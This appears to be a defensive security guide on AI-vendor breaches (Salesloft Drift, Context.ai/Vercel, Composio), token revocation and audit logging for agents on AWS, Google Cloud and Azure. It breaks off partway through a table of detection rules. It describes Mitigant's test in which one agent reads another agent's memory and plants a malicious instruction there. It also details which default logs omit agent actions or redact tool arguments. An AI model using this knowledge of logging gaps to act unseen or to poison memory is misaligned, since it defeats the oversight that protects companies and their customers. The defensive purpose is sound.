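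The delay often comes from giving every request the same review. Suppose staff make 40 requests a month and a full review takes two working days. One reviewer can finish 10 in a month of 20 working days, so the queue grows by 30. If 32 of the requests are for low-risk access, such as reading one employee's calendar, and need only an hour each, they take four days in total. The other eight take 16 days, so the same reviewer can keep up.

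Central approval is therefore worth having if the team sorts requests by risk and publishes a deadline for answering them. The team should also offer an approved alternative when it refuses a request, since the employee still has to do the work.

Software packages request no scopes but run with the agent's role, so sorting by scopes alone would put them in the wrong queue. Developers also add packages too often for a person to review each one promptly. The Mozilla.ai article recommends a private mirror, an internal copy of the registry that serves only approved versions. The mirror can apply the waiting period and check hashes automatically, so the reviewer only has to examine packages new to the company.

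## Limiting the damage when a connected vendor is breached

A careful review lowers the risk of connecting a bad vendor, but attackers can still steal the tokens a good vendor holds. The customer then has to decide what to revoke and replace before anyone knows exactly what the attackers took. Three breaches between August 2025 and May 2026 began at an AI vendor and exposed other companies' data or credentials.

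### Salesloft Drift: a website chat tool and customers' support cases

Drift is an AI chat product from Salesloft, a sales software company. Businesses put it on their websites to answer visitors. Many also connected it to Salesforce, so Drift held OAuth tokens, one per business, that gave access to their customer records.

According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an attacker had access to the company's GitHub account from March to June 2025, downloaded code and added a guest user. The attacker then got into Drift's AWS environment and took the tokens. Mandiant, the Google-owned firm that investigated, found that the attacker had used GitHub personal access tokens, which stand in for a developer's login, to look for secrets. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into the GitHub account, and Mandiant's published summary does not include an explanation either.

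Google researchers Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the thief next exported data from many companies' Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August, then searched it for AWS keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. The Hacker News (2025) gives Google's count of over 700 potentially affected organisations, some of which lost nothing.

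Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, published a timeline of the theft of its data. The thief first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August and, over the next two days, counted records and checked how many requests Salesforce would accept. On 17 August the thief exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in 3 minutes and 22 seconds, then deleted the export job. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August and notified Cloudflare on 23 August.

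Revoking the token could not protect the support cases that had already been stolen. Some contained credentials that customers had pasted in while asking for help, although Cloudflare does not require this. Cloudflare searched the stolen text, found 104 of its own API tokens and replaced them all. It saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

Salesloft at first told customers without a Salesforce connection that they were unaffected. On 28 August Google confirmed that the thief had also taken tokens for Drift Email and used them to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Elastic, a search software company, had received no notice that it was affected but found one exposed mailbox when it investigated.

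### Context.ai and Vercel: one employee's grant

Context.ai launched an AI office suite in June 2025. Its agents could act in a user's other applications through a service from another company, which Context.ai does not name. Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, was not a customer. But Context.ai (2026) reports that at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, which Vercel's Google Workspace settings appear to have allowed.

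Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) traces the attack to malware that stole a Context.ai employee's credentials in about February 2026. In March, Context.ai detected an intruder in its AWS environment, told one customer and shut the product down. Context.ai learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens. Shutting down the product would not have cancelled those tokens, because Google would keep accepting them until someone revoked them.

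According to Vercel (2026), the attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to get into his Vercel account, and moved from there into Vercel's internal systems. The attacker then read customers' environment variables, which are settings that a platform passes to a program when it runs and often include API keys and database passwords. Vercel identified a "limited subset" of affected customers and later a small number of additional accounts, but gave no totals. Customers could be exposed even if they had no dealings with Context.ai.

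Accounts conflict on whether the stolen variables were encrypted. Customers could mark a variable as sensitive, and Vercel reports the theft only of unmarked ones. A table in Trend Micro's article lists the unmarked variables as unencrypted at rest and attributes this to Guillermo Rauch, Vercel's chief executive, but the article's text reports that he said the opposite. Rauch wrote on X in April 2026 that Vercel stores all customer variables "fully encrypted at rest". Vercel's announcement of the feature, *Sensitive environment variables are now available*, also describes every variable as encrypted.

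The table is almost certainly wrong. Encryption at rest protects data from someone who copies the stored files, but the platform still decrypts a value for anyone it considers authorised. Vercel says in its training material that anyone with access to a project can read its ordinary variables, but nobody can view a sensitive variable after saving it. The attacker had gained access to systems that could decrypt the ordinary variables.

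The default setting did more harm, because developers had to mark each variable as sensitive themselves and a key stayed readable if its owner didn't think to do so. By August 2026, according to Vercel's *Config and Secret environment variables*, customers had to choose between a readable and a secret type when adding a variable.

### Composio: a broker's store of tokens

Composio is a broker that connects agents to other services. Developers build products on it, and when their users connect an account, Composio stores the token. Composio (2026) disclosed on 21 May that an attacker had entered its internal systems. It lists 5,001 leaked GitHub connections and 41 others, including 12 for Gmail and several of its own test accounts. Composio says these are about 0.3% of its active connections, which implies roughly 1.7 million in total.

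The attacker also probably had access to a cache of 5,241 API keys, which developers use to send requests to Composio. *The Composio Breach* (Kapoor, 2026) adds these probable losses to the confirmed ones and describes the total as 10,242 "doors". That total could be too low, since one developer's key may give access to many users' accounts.

The customer's settings determined how much a stolen key would have exposed. According to Composio's *Changelog* (2026), the company had begun hiding access tokens in its responses in April, but only for connections that used Composio's own OAuth applications. Customers with their own applications could presumably still retrieve the tokens if they had turned masking off. After the breach, Composio hid the tokens for all customers.

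Composio says the attacker first got in through an internal agentic tool that monitored its infrastructure and reported connector failures. The attacker used that tool to reach the systems that repair connectors automatically, then registered malicious tools in the sandbox where Composio runs tool calls and ran code there. This resembles the indirect permissions described earlier, because access to a monitoring tool led to systems that could make changes.

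In Kapoor's account for Material Security, the attack instead began when the attacker stole an employee's Gmail token, intercepted a sign-in link sent by email, and used the link to enter the monitoring tool. Composio also reports stolen Gmail tokens and intercepted links, but in a separate notice about "auxiliary systems" and without saying when this happened. Composio adds that the attacker abused this route from its staging system, a test environment, so the attacker may already have been inside. Kapoor cites only Composio's disclosure. The agentic tool is therefore the documented first point of entry, and the Gmail tokens may have been stolen before or after that entry.

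### Why some customers lost less than others

| | Salesloft Drift | Context.ai and Vercel | Composio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Customers chose Drift as a supplier; some set technical conditions | An employee signed up for a tool his employer had not bought | Developers chose Composio; their users reached it through another product |
| Scope | At Cloudflare, enough to export the text of all support cases | "Allow All" on a work Google account | Varied by connection |
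| How long stolen tokens worked | Until 20 August, 12 days after the thefts began | Not published | About eight hours for GitHub, judging by the period Composio told customers to check |
| Secrets in reachable data | API tokens in support cases | Keys and passwords in readable variables | Sign-in links in staff mail; API keys in a cache |
| Who noticed first | Salesloft and Salesforce, before they told Cloudflare | Context.ai noticed the intruder but not the token theft | Composio; a customer found further anomalies two days later |

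The Drift thefts allow the best comparison because many companies faced the same thief at the same time. Sophos (2025), a security company, used Drift without connecting it to Salesforce, so there was no Salesforce token to steal. Its subsidiary Secureworks had removed Drift and all its integrations in April 2025, months before the thefts. Both companies avoided a loss in Salesforce without having to detect anything.

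*The Salesloft incident* (2025), from the identity company Okta, reports that the thief tried a stolen token on Okta's Salesforce account and failed because Okta accepted the connection only from approved internet addresses. CyberScoop contrasts this with Zscaler, another Drift customer, which lost customer and internal data. Okta has an interest in the story because it sells identity products, but any Salesforce customer could have used the same address restrictions.

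Vetting affected these outcomes less than scope and settings did. Cloudflare, Okta and Sophos had all accepted Drift as a supplier. A review of Salesloft in the summer of 2025 would probably not have revealed an intrusion that the company did not know about. At Vercel, there may have been nothing to review, since the employee acted alone. Requiring an administrator to approve broad scopes would have stopped that chain of events at the consent screen.

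The service that holds the data may be better placed than the vendor to notice a theft, because it can see requests from all the vendor's customers together. In June 2026 a thief took Salesforce tokens from Klue, which sells software for tracking competitors. Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) reports that Salesforce alerted Klue the next day. One day was still long enough for a thief to copy data. Digital Science's *Third Party Supply Chain Incident* describes a loss of contact and sales data on those dates, through an unnamed provider whose breach closely matches Klue's.

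### Finding and revoking the grant

If the vendor of the support desk's outside AI assistant announces a breach, the administrator can start with the grant to the shared mailbox listed in the inventory. But the vendor may hold other grants that nobody recorded, or may provide a service within another product. For example, users of Hyperagent, an AI agent service, had connected accounts through Composio without necessarily choosing it themselves.

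Searching by the application's identifier is more reliable than searching by name. Vercel published the identifier of Context.ai's Google application so that other administrators could search for it. The search should cover every service connected to the vendor, even if the first announcement mentions only one. A Drift customer who checked only Salesforce would have missed the stolen mail tokens. Sophos also asked its suppliers whether the Drift breach had exposed them.

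The administrator should then revoke the grant at the provider, in this case the mail service. Pressing "disconnect" in the vendor's product may delete only the vendor's copy of the token. Composio warns that deleting a connection does not guarantee that the token stops working, and advises customers, "Rotate, don't just delete." Hyperagent gives its users the same warning about its own disconnect button in *Composio Security Incident* (2026).

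A vendor cannot always revoke a token. Composio could not do so for under 5% of its connections. Google, for example, refuses a vendor's request to revoke a token if a Workspace administrator approved the application for the organisation. The token keeps working until the customer's administrator removes the application in the Workspace console. If the 5% applies to all 1.7 million of Composio's connections, up to about 85,000 could have needed action by somebody else.

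API keys are even harder for a vendor to revoke than OAuth tokens. Composio could cancel them at only a few providers, so most users had to delete the old key and create a new one themselves. Salesloft invalidated the OAuth tokens centrally, but customers likewise had to replace the API keys they had given to Drift.

After revoking access, the administrator should confirm that the access has ended. Hyperagent checked Composio's revocations independently instead of relying on Composio's list. Cloudflare disabled the Drift user account in Salesforce, revoked the application's identifier and secrets, and removed Salesloft's software and browser extensions from its systems.

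A company may put off revocation because it interrupts work, but waiting for proof that its own token was stolen is risky. Hatz AI's *Composio Tool Deprecation* reports that Composio initially indicated that Hatz was unaffected, then late on 23 May advised all customers to replace their keys and reset their connections. For the support desk, losing drafted replies for a few days does little harm compared with leaving a stranger able to read all its mail. If the connection runs something essential, such as payments, the company may need a manual substitute ready before it can revoke as quickly.

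### Replacing every secret the thief could have read

Revoking a breached vendor's access to a mailbox does not change a database password that someone emailed to the support desk last year. The company therefore has to search everything the stolen token could reach for credentials, because the logs may not show everything the thief read. It then has to replace each credential at the service that issued it.

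Larsen and colleagues recommend searching for the prefix shared by all long-term AWS key identifiers, for words such as "password" and "secret", and for the addresses of the company's login pages. Cloudflare wrote its own scanners, which looked for known key formats and for strings too random to be ordinary text. Such scanners will miss a password made of ordinary words unless something nearby identifies it.

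A company's secrets can also leak through someone else's breach. On 9 August, three days before the first login to Cloudflare's Salesforce account, the thief tested what appeared to be a Cloudflare customer's API token, but it was invalid. Cloudflare does not know where the token came from, but suggests it may have come from another Drift customer's data. It therefore advises companies to review the support tickets they sent to their vendors as well as those they received.

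A stolen database password still works after the project that stored it is deleted, so Vercel told customers to replace exposed credentials before deleting a project. Upstash (2026), a database provider whose customers often use Vercel, advised them to replace every Upstash credential currently or previously stored there.

Replacing credentials can be a lot of work. Trend Micro estimates that a Vercel project commonly has 10 to 30 variables, so a company with 50 projects could have 500 to 1,500 credentials. One person replacing 20 a day would need 25 to 75 working days. The company should begin with credentials that can change production systems, create other credentials or read personal data, and leave keys for test systems until last. It should normally create each new credential and switch the software to it before cancelling the old one. If there are signs that a thief is already using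 a credential, the company should cancel it immediately, even though this causes an outage.

### Searching the logs and notifying people

The exposure window begins when the thief could first have used the token, which is often well before the vendor's announcement. Composio told customers to check GitHub activity from 1:05 to 9:15 a.m. Pacific time on 21 May. Hyperagent gave its users a window starting about two hours earlier, after Composio's investigation suggested that other tokens might also have been exposed. When start times differ, it is safer to use the earliest.

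Salesloft published a list of the IP addresses that genuine Drift traffic comes from. A customer could treat any successful Drift connection from another address as suspect, which is a broader test than looking only for the thief's known addresses. At Cloudflare, the thief deleted the export job, but investigators reconstructed the theft from other log entries. None of this is possible once the logs have expired, so customers have to decide before a breach how long to keep them.

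Alerts from other companies can also help to date a theft. Trend Micro describes a Vercel customer who said OpenAI warned him on 10 April, nine days before Vercel's disclosure, about a leaked key he had stored only in Vercel. This is one person's account and does not show that Vercel knew of the breach at the time, but a company that receives such a warning should investigate every place where it stored the key.

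Companies have to start notifying customers before they finish investigating. Cloudflare notified affected customers on 2 September, ten days after learning of the breach and 16 days after the export. By then it could tell them what the thief had taken, but the thief had held any keys they had pasted into tickets for over two weeks. Hyperagent sent its first notices within a day and expanded them as it learned more. Notifying early is better when the recipient can act on an incomplete warning, for example by replacing a key.

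Context.ai informed only one customer in March because it had not identified the token theft. If it had warned every user who had connected an account, Vercel might have revoked the grant before the attacker got further. The published timelines are too vague to show whether a warning would have arrived in time. Trend Micro notes that the EU's 72-hour notification period for personal data breaches starts when the responsible company becomes aware of the breach.

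### Making a stolen token less useful

Shorter lifetimes for access tokens do little against a thief who also has the refresh token. A limit on the grant itself would be stronger. If Cloudflare's grant to Drift had lapsed every 30 days unless someone renewed it, it would have had about a 15% chance (4.5 / 30) of lapsing in the roughly four and a half days between the thief's first login and the export. At Composio, the thief had the GitHub tokens for only hours, so the same limit would have been less likely to help. A lapse after a period without use could have helped at Vercel, but only if the employee had stopped using Context.ai's suite.

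Short credential lifetimes would probably help more inside the vendor's own systems. Attackers used GitHub personal access tokens in both the Drift and Klue breaches. Klue has since blocked these tokens and moved its workflows to credentials that expire automatically.

A sender-bound token works only for the program that received it. In one method, DPoP, the program keeps a private key and signs each request with it, so a copy of the token is useless without the key. Mutual TLS achieves a similar result with certificates. Either method could have stopped the replay of Drift's or Context.ai's tokens, unless the thief had also taken the private keys. That was a real risk, because the thief was inside the environment where the vendor used the tokens. Keeping the keys in separate hardware would make them harder to steal. But at Composio, the attacker could run code in the vendor's sandbox and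 might have been able to send requests through the legitimate program without stealing the keys. Both methods also require support from the vendor and the service holding the data.

The best evidence is for IP address restrictions, and it comes from Okta's experience with Drift. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) reports that the same controls protected the company when thieves stole tokens from Gainsight, another vendor, that autumn. They would very probably have protected Cloudflare too, since the thief connected from two addresses that Salesloft lists as malicious. Protecting Vercel would have depended on whether Google could limit that grant to Context.ai's addresses, and Okta points out that many online services lack this feature.

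At Composio, restricting developers' API keys to approved addresses could have stopped someone from using the cached keys elsewhere, though code running inside the sandbox could still have used them. Composio introduced these restrictions after the breach, basing each customer's list on the addresses they had used in the previous two weeks. Valid keys then stopped working for customers whose addresses changed, so it is better to set up the list before an emergency.

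With customer-held encryption keys, the vendor must use a key the customer controls to decrypt a stored token. The customer can see each use of the key in a log and block further use. WorkOS (2025) and Metorial's *Bring your own KMS keys* (2026) describe versions of this for stored credentials, and Composio has announced plans for one. According to AWS's *Quick Research now supports customer managed keys* (2026), customers can cut off a compromised key within 15 minutes.

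Blocking the key does not stop a thief from using tokens they have already decrypted and copied, so it would not have ended the thief's access to Cloudflare's Salesforce account or to the 5,001 GitHub connections. But Composio's customers could have locked their remaining tokens without waiting for Composio, and they might have seen in the log which tokens someone had decrypted. At Vercel, a thief using authorised systems could still have read ordinary variables, but a customer might have noticed the unusual requests.

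Keeping secrets out of tickets and mail would have left the Drift thief with few or no credentials to use elsewhere, though the thief would still have taken names, contact details and the text of support cases. A written rule is not enough, since Cloudflare's customers pasted in tokens that nobody had required. A form that recognises common key formats can stop the customer before the text is saved, and a regular scan can find what the form missed. Vercel's sensitive setting similarly protects variables by letting the program use a value without letting a person read it back.

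Mail needs a different fix because services automatically send secrets there, such as sign-in links and password resets, which let anyone who can read the mail log in to another system. Composio recommends turning off sign-in by emailed link for auxiliary systems. For the support desk, the simplest precaution is to ensure no account uses the shared mailbox for either, since the AI assistant's vendor can read everything that arrives there.

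## Choosing which AI activity to record

After a breach, a company can search only the records it was already keeping. By default, cloud platforms record who created an agent or changed its role, but omit much of what the agent then read, wrote or sent.

### What each kind of record can answer

Suppose the support desk learns that one customer's orders have appeared on a public website. Each layer of activity answers a different question about how they got there:

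| Layer | Question it answers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to resources | Did someone widen the agent's role, add a tool or switch off a log? | Any use of permissions that already existed |
| Operations on data | Which identity read the orders, and when? | Why it read them |
| Prompts and replies | What text led the model to act, and what did it answer? | Anything that happened without the model |
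| Tool calls with arguments | What did the agent ask each tool to do, and for which customer? | Code that used the role directly |
| Network and process activity | Which program on the machine ran, and where did it connect? | Usually the content, because of encryption |
| Third-party application access | Which outside application used its grant, and from what address? | What the vendor did with the data afterwards |

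A malicious package that copies the orders table with the role's credentials makes no tool call and sends nothing to the model, so the prompt and tool logs would look normal. The company would need the data and network records to detect the copying. After a prompt injection, the database reads may look like ordinary work, and the prompt is the best evidence of where the instruction came from.

### What Amazon records by default

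CloudTrail, AWS's log of requests, divides activity into management events, which are mostly changes to resources, and data events, which are operations on or within them. AWS records management events automatically, but customers have to turn on recording of data events and pay for it.

Articles about Bedrock disagree over whether a call to a model is a management event, probably because the answer depends on the endpoint, the address to which the program sends the call. AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail* confirms that the two endpoints differ. The table combines that page with AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* and the AgentCore documentation:

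| Activity | Event type | On by default |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary or streamed model call through bedrock-runtime | Management | Yes |
| Model call through bedrock-mantle | Data | No |
| Two-way streaming, or starting an asynchronous model job | Data | No |
| Running an agent built with the older Bedrock Agents service | Data | No |
| Searching a Bedrock document store | Data | No |
| Checking text against a guardrail | Data | No |
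| Creating, changing or deleting an AgentCore resource | Management | Yes |
| Running an AgentCore agent, using its memory or starting a code interpreter | Data | No |
| Calling a tool through AgentCore Gateway | Data | No |

AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide* shows that AWS began recommending bedrock-runtime for new applications in August 2026. AWS still supports bedrock-mantle, so a company's older applications may make model calls through it that don't appear in the company's default logs. Even with data events turned on, a search limited to Bedrock's usual event source misses these calls because bedrock-mantle has a separate event source.

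A streamed call through bedrock-runtime produces a second management event when the reply ends, with the number of tokens (pieces of text a model processes) used. The second event has the same name and identity as the first, so a query that includes both will count each streamed call twice. The two events have different values in the event-type field.

Neither event contains the prompt. To record prompts, the customer needs a separate feature, model invocation logging. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* states that this feature is off by default, covers one region at a time, and works only for bedrock-runtime. *Bedrock mantle endpoint activity missing from CloudWatch model invocation logs* describes a customer who sent the same kind of test request through both endpoints and found the bedrock-mantle request missing from the logs. To record prompts sent through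 bedrock-mantle, the customer has to log them in its own application.

Each log entry holds up to 100 KB of input and 100 KB of output. AWS stores anything larger as a separate file in S3, its file storage service, if the customer has set up a location there. An agent resends the growing conversation with every call, so its input can exceed the limit in a long session. One of AWS's sample events has 18,694 input tokens, or roughly 75 KB of English text. A company that logs only to CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, could lose the text of its longest sessions, including those in which the agent read a long document from an outsider.

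Whoever sets up these logs should send a harmless request through each endpoint and region in use, then look for it in each log. This takes a few minutes and reveals most of the gaps above.

### Mitigant's replay of the AgentCore attack

In June 2026, Mitigant tested what a defender would see if an attacker exploited the broad role created by the AgentCore starter toolkit. It set up two agents in one AWS account, gave the first the toolkit's role and used that agent to attack the second. In less than a minute, the first agent downloaded the second's container image, found the identifier of its memory store there, and read the conversation history with a single request. It then wrote a malicious instruction into the memory, ran code in an interpreter and sent the second agent a prompt.

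With default logging, CloudTrail recorded that the first agent's role listed memory stores and agents and downloaded an image, but it recorded none of the later steps. An investigator would have had grounds for suspicion but no evidence that anyone had read or changed the memory.

Mitigant then looked at the same attack with data events turned on. The missing steps appeared among a much larger number of routine memory reads. The write to memory appeared too, but AWS had replaced its content with a notice that it was hidden for security reasons. An investigator could therefore prove that one agent had written to another's memory, but could not see the planted instruction.

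Logging inside the second agent would not have helped with this, because the first agent wrote to the store directly. The investigator would have to read the store itself before the planted record disappeared. According to AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, customers have been able to set an expiry time for long-term memory records since October 2026. A short expiry time could remove the threat but also delete the evidence before the investigator reads it.

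Mitigant built both agents and sells the attack simulation it used. But its finding about hidden content fits AWS's samples for AgentCore Gateway, which passes an agent's calls to its tools. In AWS's *Understanding Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway CloudTrail events*, the sample event for a successful call includes the tool's name, but AWS has redacted the arguments and the result. Such an event would show that the support agent looked up an order, but not whose order it was. A company that wants the arguments has to record them in the agent's code or in the tool.

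AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway event types* explains that errors in these records appear inside the response instead of in CloudTrail's usual error fields, so a standard search for refused requests would find none.

### Defaults on Google Cloud and Azure

Google Cloud's Admin Activity logs record changes to resources, and customers cannot disable them, according to *Vertex AI audit logging information*. To see who called a model, a customer has to enable Data Access logs, as *Enable Data Access audit logs* explains. Even then, the log attributes every call made with a standard API key to the single service account behind that key. Calls made in "express mode", which do not belong to a customer's project, produce no Data Access log that the customer can see.

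Prompt logging on Google Cloud is also off by default, according to Google Cloud's *Log and share requests and responses*. The logging covers Gemini and Anthropic's Claude models, and Google describes the output as samples of requests and responses. Sampling is adequate for judging the quality of replies but poor for investigating an attack. If a customer kept a random 10% of calls, an attack that took five calls would have a 59% chance (0.9^5) of leaving nothing in the log.

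Azure also records changes to resources automatically, in its activity log. Records of individual model calls go to resource logs, which Azure does not keep until the customer creates a diagnostic setting. The standard request logs for Azure OpenAI contain details such as the operation and its duration but not the prompt, so the customer has to capture prompts in the application or in a gateway in front of the model.

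### OAuth activity and how long records last

The useful records for the outside AI assistant connected to the support mailbox are in the mail provider's tenant. Google Workspace has an OAuth log that shows when users authorise and revoke applications. Microsoft splits this information between Entra, its identity service, which records consents and sign-ins, and the Microsoft 365 audit log, which records activity in mail and files. After a vendor breach, the administrator needs both the consent and activity records, because a record of consent does not show what the application later read.

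These are the usual retention periods if the customer does nothing:

| Record | On by default | Kept for |
|---|---|---|
| AWS management events | Yes | 90 days |
| AWS data events | No | As long as the customer stores them |
| Google Cloud Admin Activity logs | Yes | 400 days |
| Google Cloud Data Access logs for models | No | 30 days |
| Azure activity log | Yes | 90 days |
| Azure resource logs | No | As long as the customer stores them |
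| Google Workspace OAuth log | Yes | About six months |
| Entra sign-in and audit logs | Yes | 30 days with a premium licence, 7 without |
| Microsoft 365 audit log | Usually | 180 days, or a year for some records under costlier licences |

Licences and settings alter these periods, so an administrator should check the date of the oldest record in the tenant. Thirty days can be too short for investigating a vendor breach. Context.ai detected its intruder in March 2026, but Vercel did not disclose its own breach until 19 April. A customer who first opened a 30-day log that day would have found nothing from before 20 March, and could have missed the first use of a stolen token.

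The remedy is to export the records to storage the company controls. On AWS this means creating a trail, which delivers events to an S3 bucket. AWS now recommends CloudWatch instead of CloudTrail Lake, a searchable store that it closed to new customers on 31 May 2026, according to its *CloudTrail Lake availability change*. Some older guides suggest CloudTrail Lake. The agents and the people who run them should not be able to delete the exported copy, so a separate account is a sensible place for it.

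### Joining the records into one trace

An investigator wants to follow one request from the employee to the data. No single AWS log covers that whole path, but the records share some identifiers. For the support agent, they could fit together like this:

1. The chat application creates a trace identifier when the employee asks her question, and stores it with her login.
2. The agent attaches the identifier to each model call as metadata, which AWS copies into the prompt log. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock expands support for request-level usage attribution* (2026) extended this to all the main model calls on bedrock-runtime in May.
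3. When the agent calls a tool through the gateway, the data event includes the employee's identifier from her login token, the tool's name and the identifiers of any requests the gateway made as a result.
4. If the tool reads an AWS database, the investigator looks for that request identifier in the database's own data events, which should show the role and the table.

The trail covers only activity within AWS. For the complaint in Salesforce, the investigator would have to match the trail against Salesforce's log by account and time.

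The metadata in the second step comes from the agent's code, so a compromised agent could supply a false identifier. But AWS itself fills in the caller's role and session name. If the developer creates a separate session for each employee and names it after that employee's internal identifier, the name appears in the prompt log whatever the agent does later.

When employees share an identity, an investigator may not be able to trace a request to one person. Suppose all employees' questions run under one role with one session name, and the agent handles 10,000 questions in an eight-hour day, each taking 15 seconds. About five questions are in progress at any moment (10,000 × 15 / 28,800), so a database read at a known second could belong to any of five employees. If several agents use the same role, the investigator also cannot be sure which agent made the request. For gateway calls, CloudTrail's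 usual identity field lists the caller as "anonymous", so a search that ignores the token details cannot distinguish one employee from another.

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what programs do, offers a more general way to connect the steps. It records each step as a span, with a start, an end and a link to the step that caused it. All the spans from one request share a trace identifier. Its conventions for generative AI define common field names for the model, the agent, the tool, the conversation and the number of tokens, so an investigator can use the same query on agents built with different frameworks. The conventions make recording prompts, replies and tool arguments optional because they may be sensitive. A developer has to add the user's identifier separately.

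AgentCore supports this, but AWS's *Add observability to your Amazon Bedrock AgentCore resources* explains that customers get only basic metrics until they add OpenTelemetry to the agent's code. Viewing traces also requires a one-time setting. Since October 2026, version 1.0 of AWS's command-line tool has switched this setting on by default when it deploys an agent, but agents deployed earlier may not have it.

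Spans from the agent's code make it easy to follow normal work, but they are weaker evidence than CloudTrail records. A malicious package in the same process could omit or alter spans, whereas AWS writes CloudTrail records outside the agent's machine. A database read that appears in CloudTrail without a matching span is therefore worth investigating.

### What the records cost

Suppose the support agent answers 10,000 questions a day, or 300,000 in a 30-day month. Each question takes three streamed model calls and produces five data events: one agent run, two tool calls, one memory operation and one database read. Suppose also that each model call's prompt and reply come to 40 KB together. At the prices AWS lists for CloudTrail and CloudWatch, the monthly charges would be:

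| Record | Volume | Price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls, first copy | 1.8 million management events | Free | $0 |
| Model calls, second copy | 1.8 million management events | $2.00 per 100,000 | $36.00 |
| Agent, tool, memory and database activity | 1.5 million data events | $0.10 per 100,000 | $1.50 |
| Prompts and replies sent to CloudWatch | About 34 GB | $0.50 per GB | About $17 |

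Storage and searches cost extra, and the last row assumes that prompt logs cost the same to ingest as the CloudTrail records in AWS's pricing example. Still, recording the data events missing from Mitigant's default logs would cost this company less than two dollars. The largest charge is for a duplicate, which a company can create by accident if one team sets up a trail for the whole organisation and another sets one up for a single account.

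Data events become expensive to record when software reads huge numbers of small files. A job that reads 50 million files a day would produce 1.5 billion events a month, which would cost $1,500 to record. AWS lets customers select data events by resource, so the company could leave out that job's bucket if it holds nothing sensitive and still record activity in the bucket of customer files.

AWS's *Enable CloudTrail data event logging for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway resources* advises customers to be careful about how long they leave data event logging on for a busy gateway. That makes sense for troubleshooting but works less well for security, because a company that turns logging on only after discovering a theft will not have the earlier records it needs.

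### The risk of keeping prompts

Privacy is a better reason than cost to limit prompt logging. The support agent's prompts contain orders, complaints and whatever customers have pasted in, possibly including passwords. The access policy limits each employee to one department's orders, but the prompt log holds orders from every department. Anyone who can read the log can therefore see orders the policy is meant to keep from them, and a thief who gets into the log may not need to break into the database.

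However, if the company does not record prompts, it may know that the agent sent an email to a stranger but not which complaint contained the injection, so it cannot search for other complaints from the same attacker. It may also struggle to tell customers what the email disclosed.

As a reasonable compromise, a company can keep full prompts only for agents that read outsiders' text and can also reach private data or send messages, and delete those prompts after 30 to 90 days. It can keep the tool calls longer, with order numbers in place of the orders. AWS's *Model Invocations* points customers to a masking feature for sensitive data in CloudWatch. Masking tends to work best on values with a fixed format, such as card numbers, and will miss much of the sensitive information a customer might write in a complaint. Fewer people should therefore have access to the log than to the agent, and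 the company should record who reads it.

Small fields can leak data as well. On bedrock-mantle, AWS copies any metadata the customer attaches to a model call into the data event word for word, so developers should keep secrets out of the metadata. AWS also recommends a random identifier instead of an email address in the login token. The company then needs to keep the list that links identifiers to people for at least as long as the logs, or it won't be able to identify an employee who has since left.

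### A minimum set, in order

A company that can't set everything up at once could add the records in this order:

1. **Changes to resources**, from every account and region, kept for at least a year in a separate account. They cost little, contain little personal data, and show whether someone has switched off the other logs.
2. **Operations on sensitive data**, starting with the databases and files that agents can reach. These are the best evidence of what a thief took, whichever route the thief used.
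3. **Third-party application access**, exported from the mail and file tenants before the default retention ends. If a vendor is breached, the company's own cloud logs may show nothing.
4. **Agent runs, tool calls and memory operations**, with a separate identity for each agent and an identifier for each user. If the identities are shared, the company should separate them before paying for more logs.
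5. **Tool arguments**, recorded by the company's own code with sensitive values removed, because the gateway's log redacts them.
6. **Network connections** from machines that run outside packages, including the destination and the amount of data sent. The company should move this up to third place if its agents load packages or skills that nobody has reviewed.
7. **Prompts and replies**, for the agents most exposed to injection, with few readers and a fixed deletion date.

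## Detecting misuse that a configuration review cannot show

With the right logs, a company can look for misuse as it happens. A configuration review shows which actions are possible, while runtime monitoring records which of them occur, in what order and for whom. If a logged action is not among those the review listed, the reviewer missed a permission. Most misuse, however, involves actions the review did list. For example, the permission that lets the support agent read one order for an employee would also let it read every order for a thief.

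| Failure | What a configuration review sees | What monitoring sees |
|---|---|---|
| Unused broad role | The role and everything it allows | Nothing until somebody uses it |
| Valid token in a thief's hands | A legitimate grant with approved scopes | Logins from an unfamiliar address, or unusual requests |
| Agent redirected by injected text | The tools and permissions that make this possible | Tool calls that don't fit the user's request |
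| Tool changed after approval | A new version, if the company installs the tool itself | Calls or network connections the tool never made before |
| Bulk reading within permitted limits | Permission to read the whole table | How many records the identity read, and how fast |
| Logging switched off | The setting, at the next review | The change and who made it, if another log is still running |

### When the review is the better method

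A broad role that nobody uses produces no events, so monitoring can't find it before an intruder does. The same is true of a key in a public storage bucket or an overly broad OAuth grant. Before the theft, Vercel could have found its employee's "Allow All" grant to Context.ai in its Google Workspace settings, without having to recognise an attack.

Findings from a configuration review are also more certain than those from runtime monitoring. Anyone who reads a role's policy can confirm that it allows access to payroll, whereas an unusual burst of reads may be theft or ordinary heavy use.

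Companies need both runtime monitoring and configuration reviews to catch missing logs. If someone switches off a log, monitoring can detect the change within minutes, while a monthly review would find it about 15 days later on average. But if a company never turned on a log, such as Amazon's prompt logging, there is no change for monitoring to detect, so only a review would reveal the gap.

### Five kinds of detection

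Detection rules differ mainly in what the company has to know beforehand. These could protect the support desk:

| Kind | Rule in plain language | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Known indicators | Alert if anyone logs in from an address that investigators have linked to a theft | The first victims have no list |
| Fixed rules | Alert whenever someone creates a new key for an administrator | Somebody has to think of the rule in advance |
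| Departure from a baseline | Alert if the AI assistant reads ten times as many messages in an hour as it ever has | New features and busy days look like attacks |
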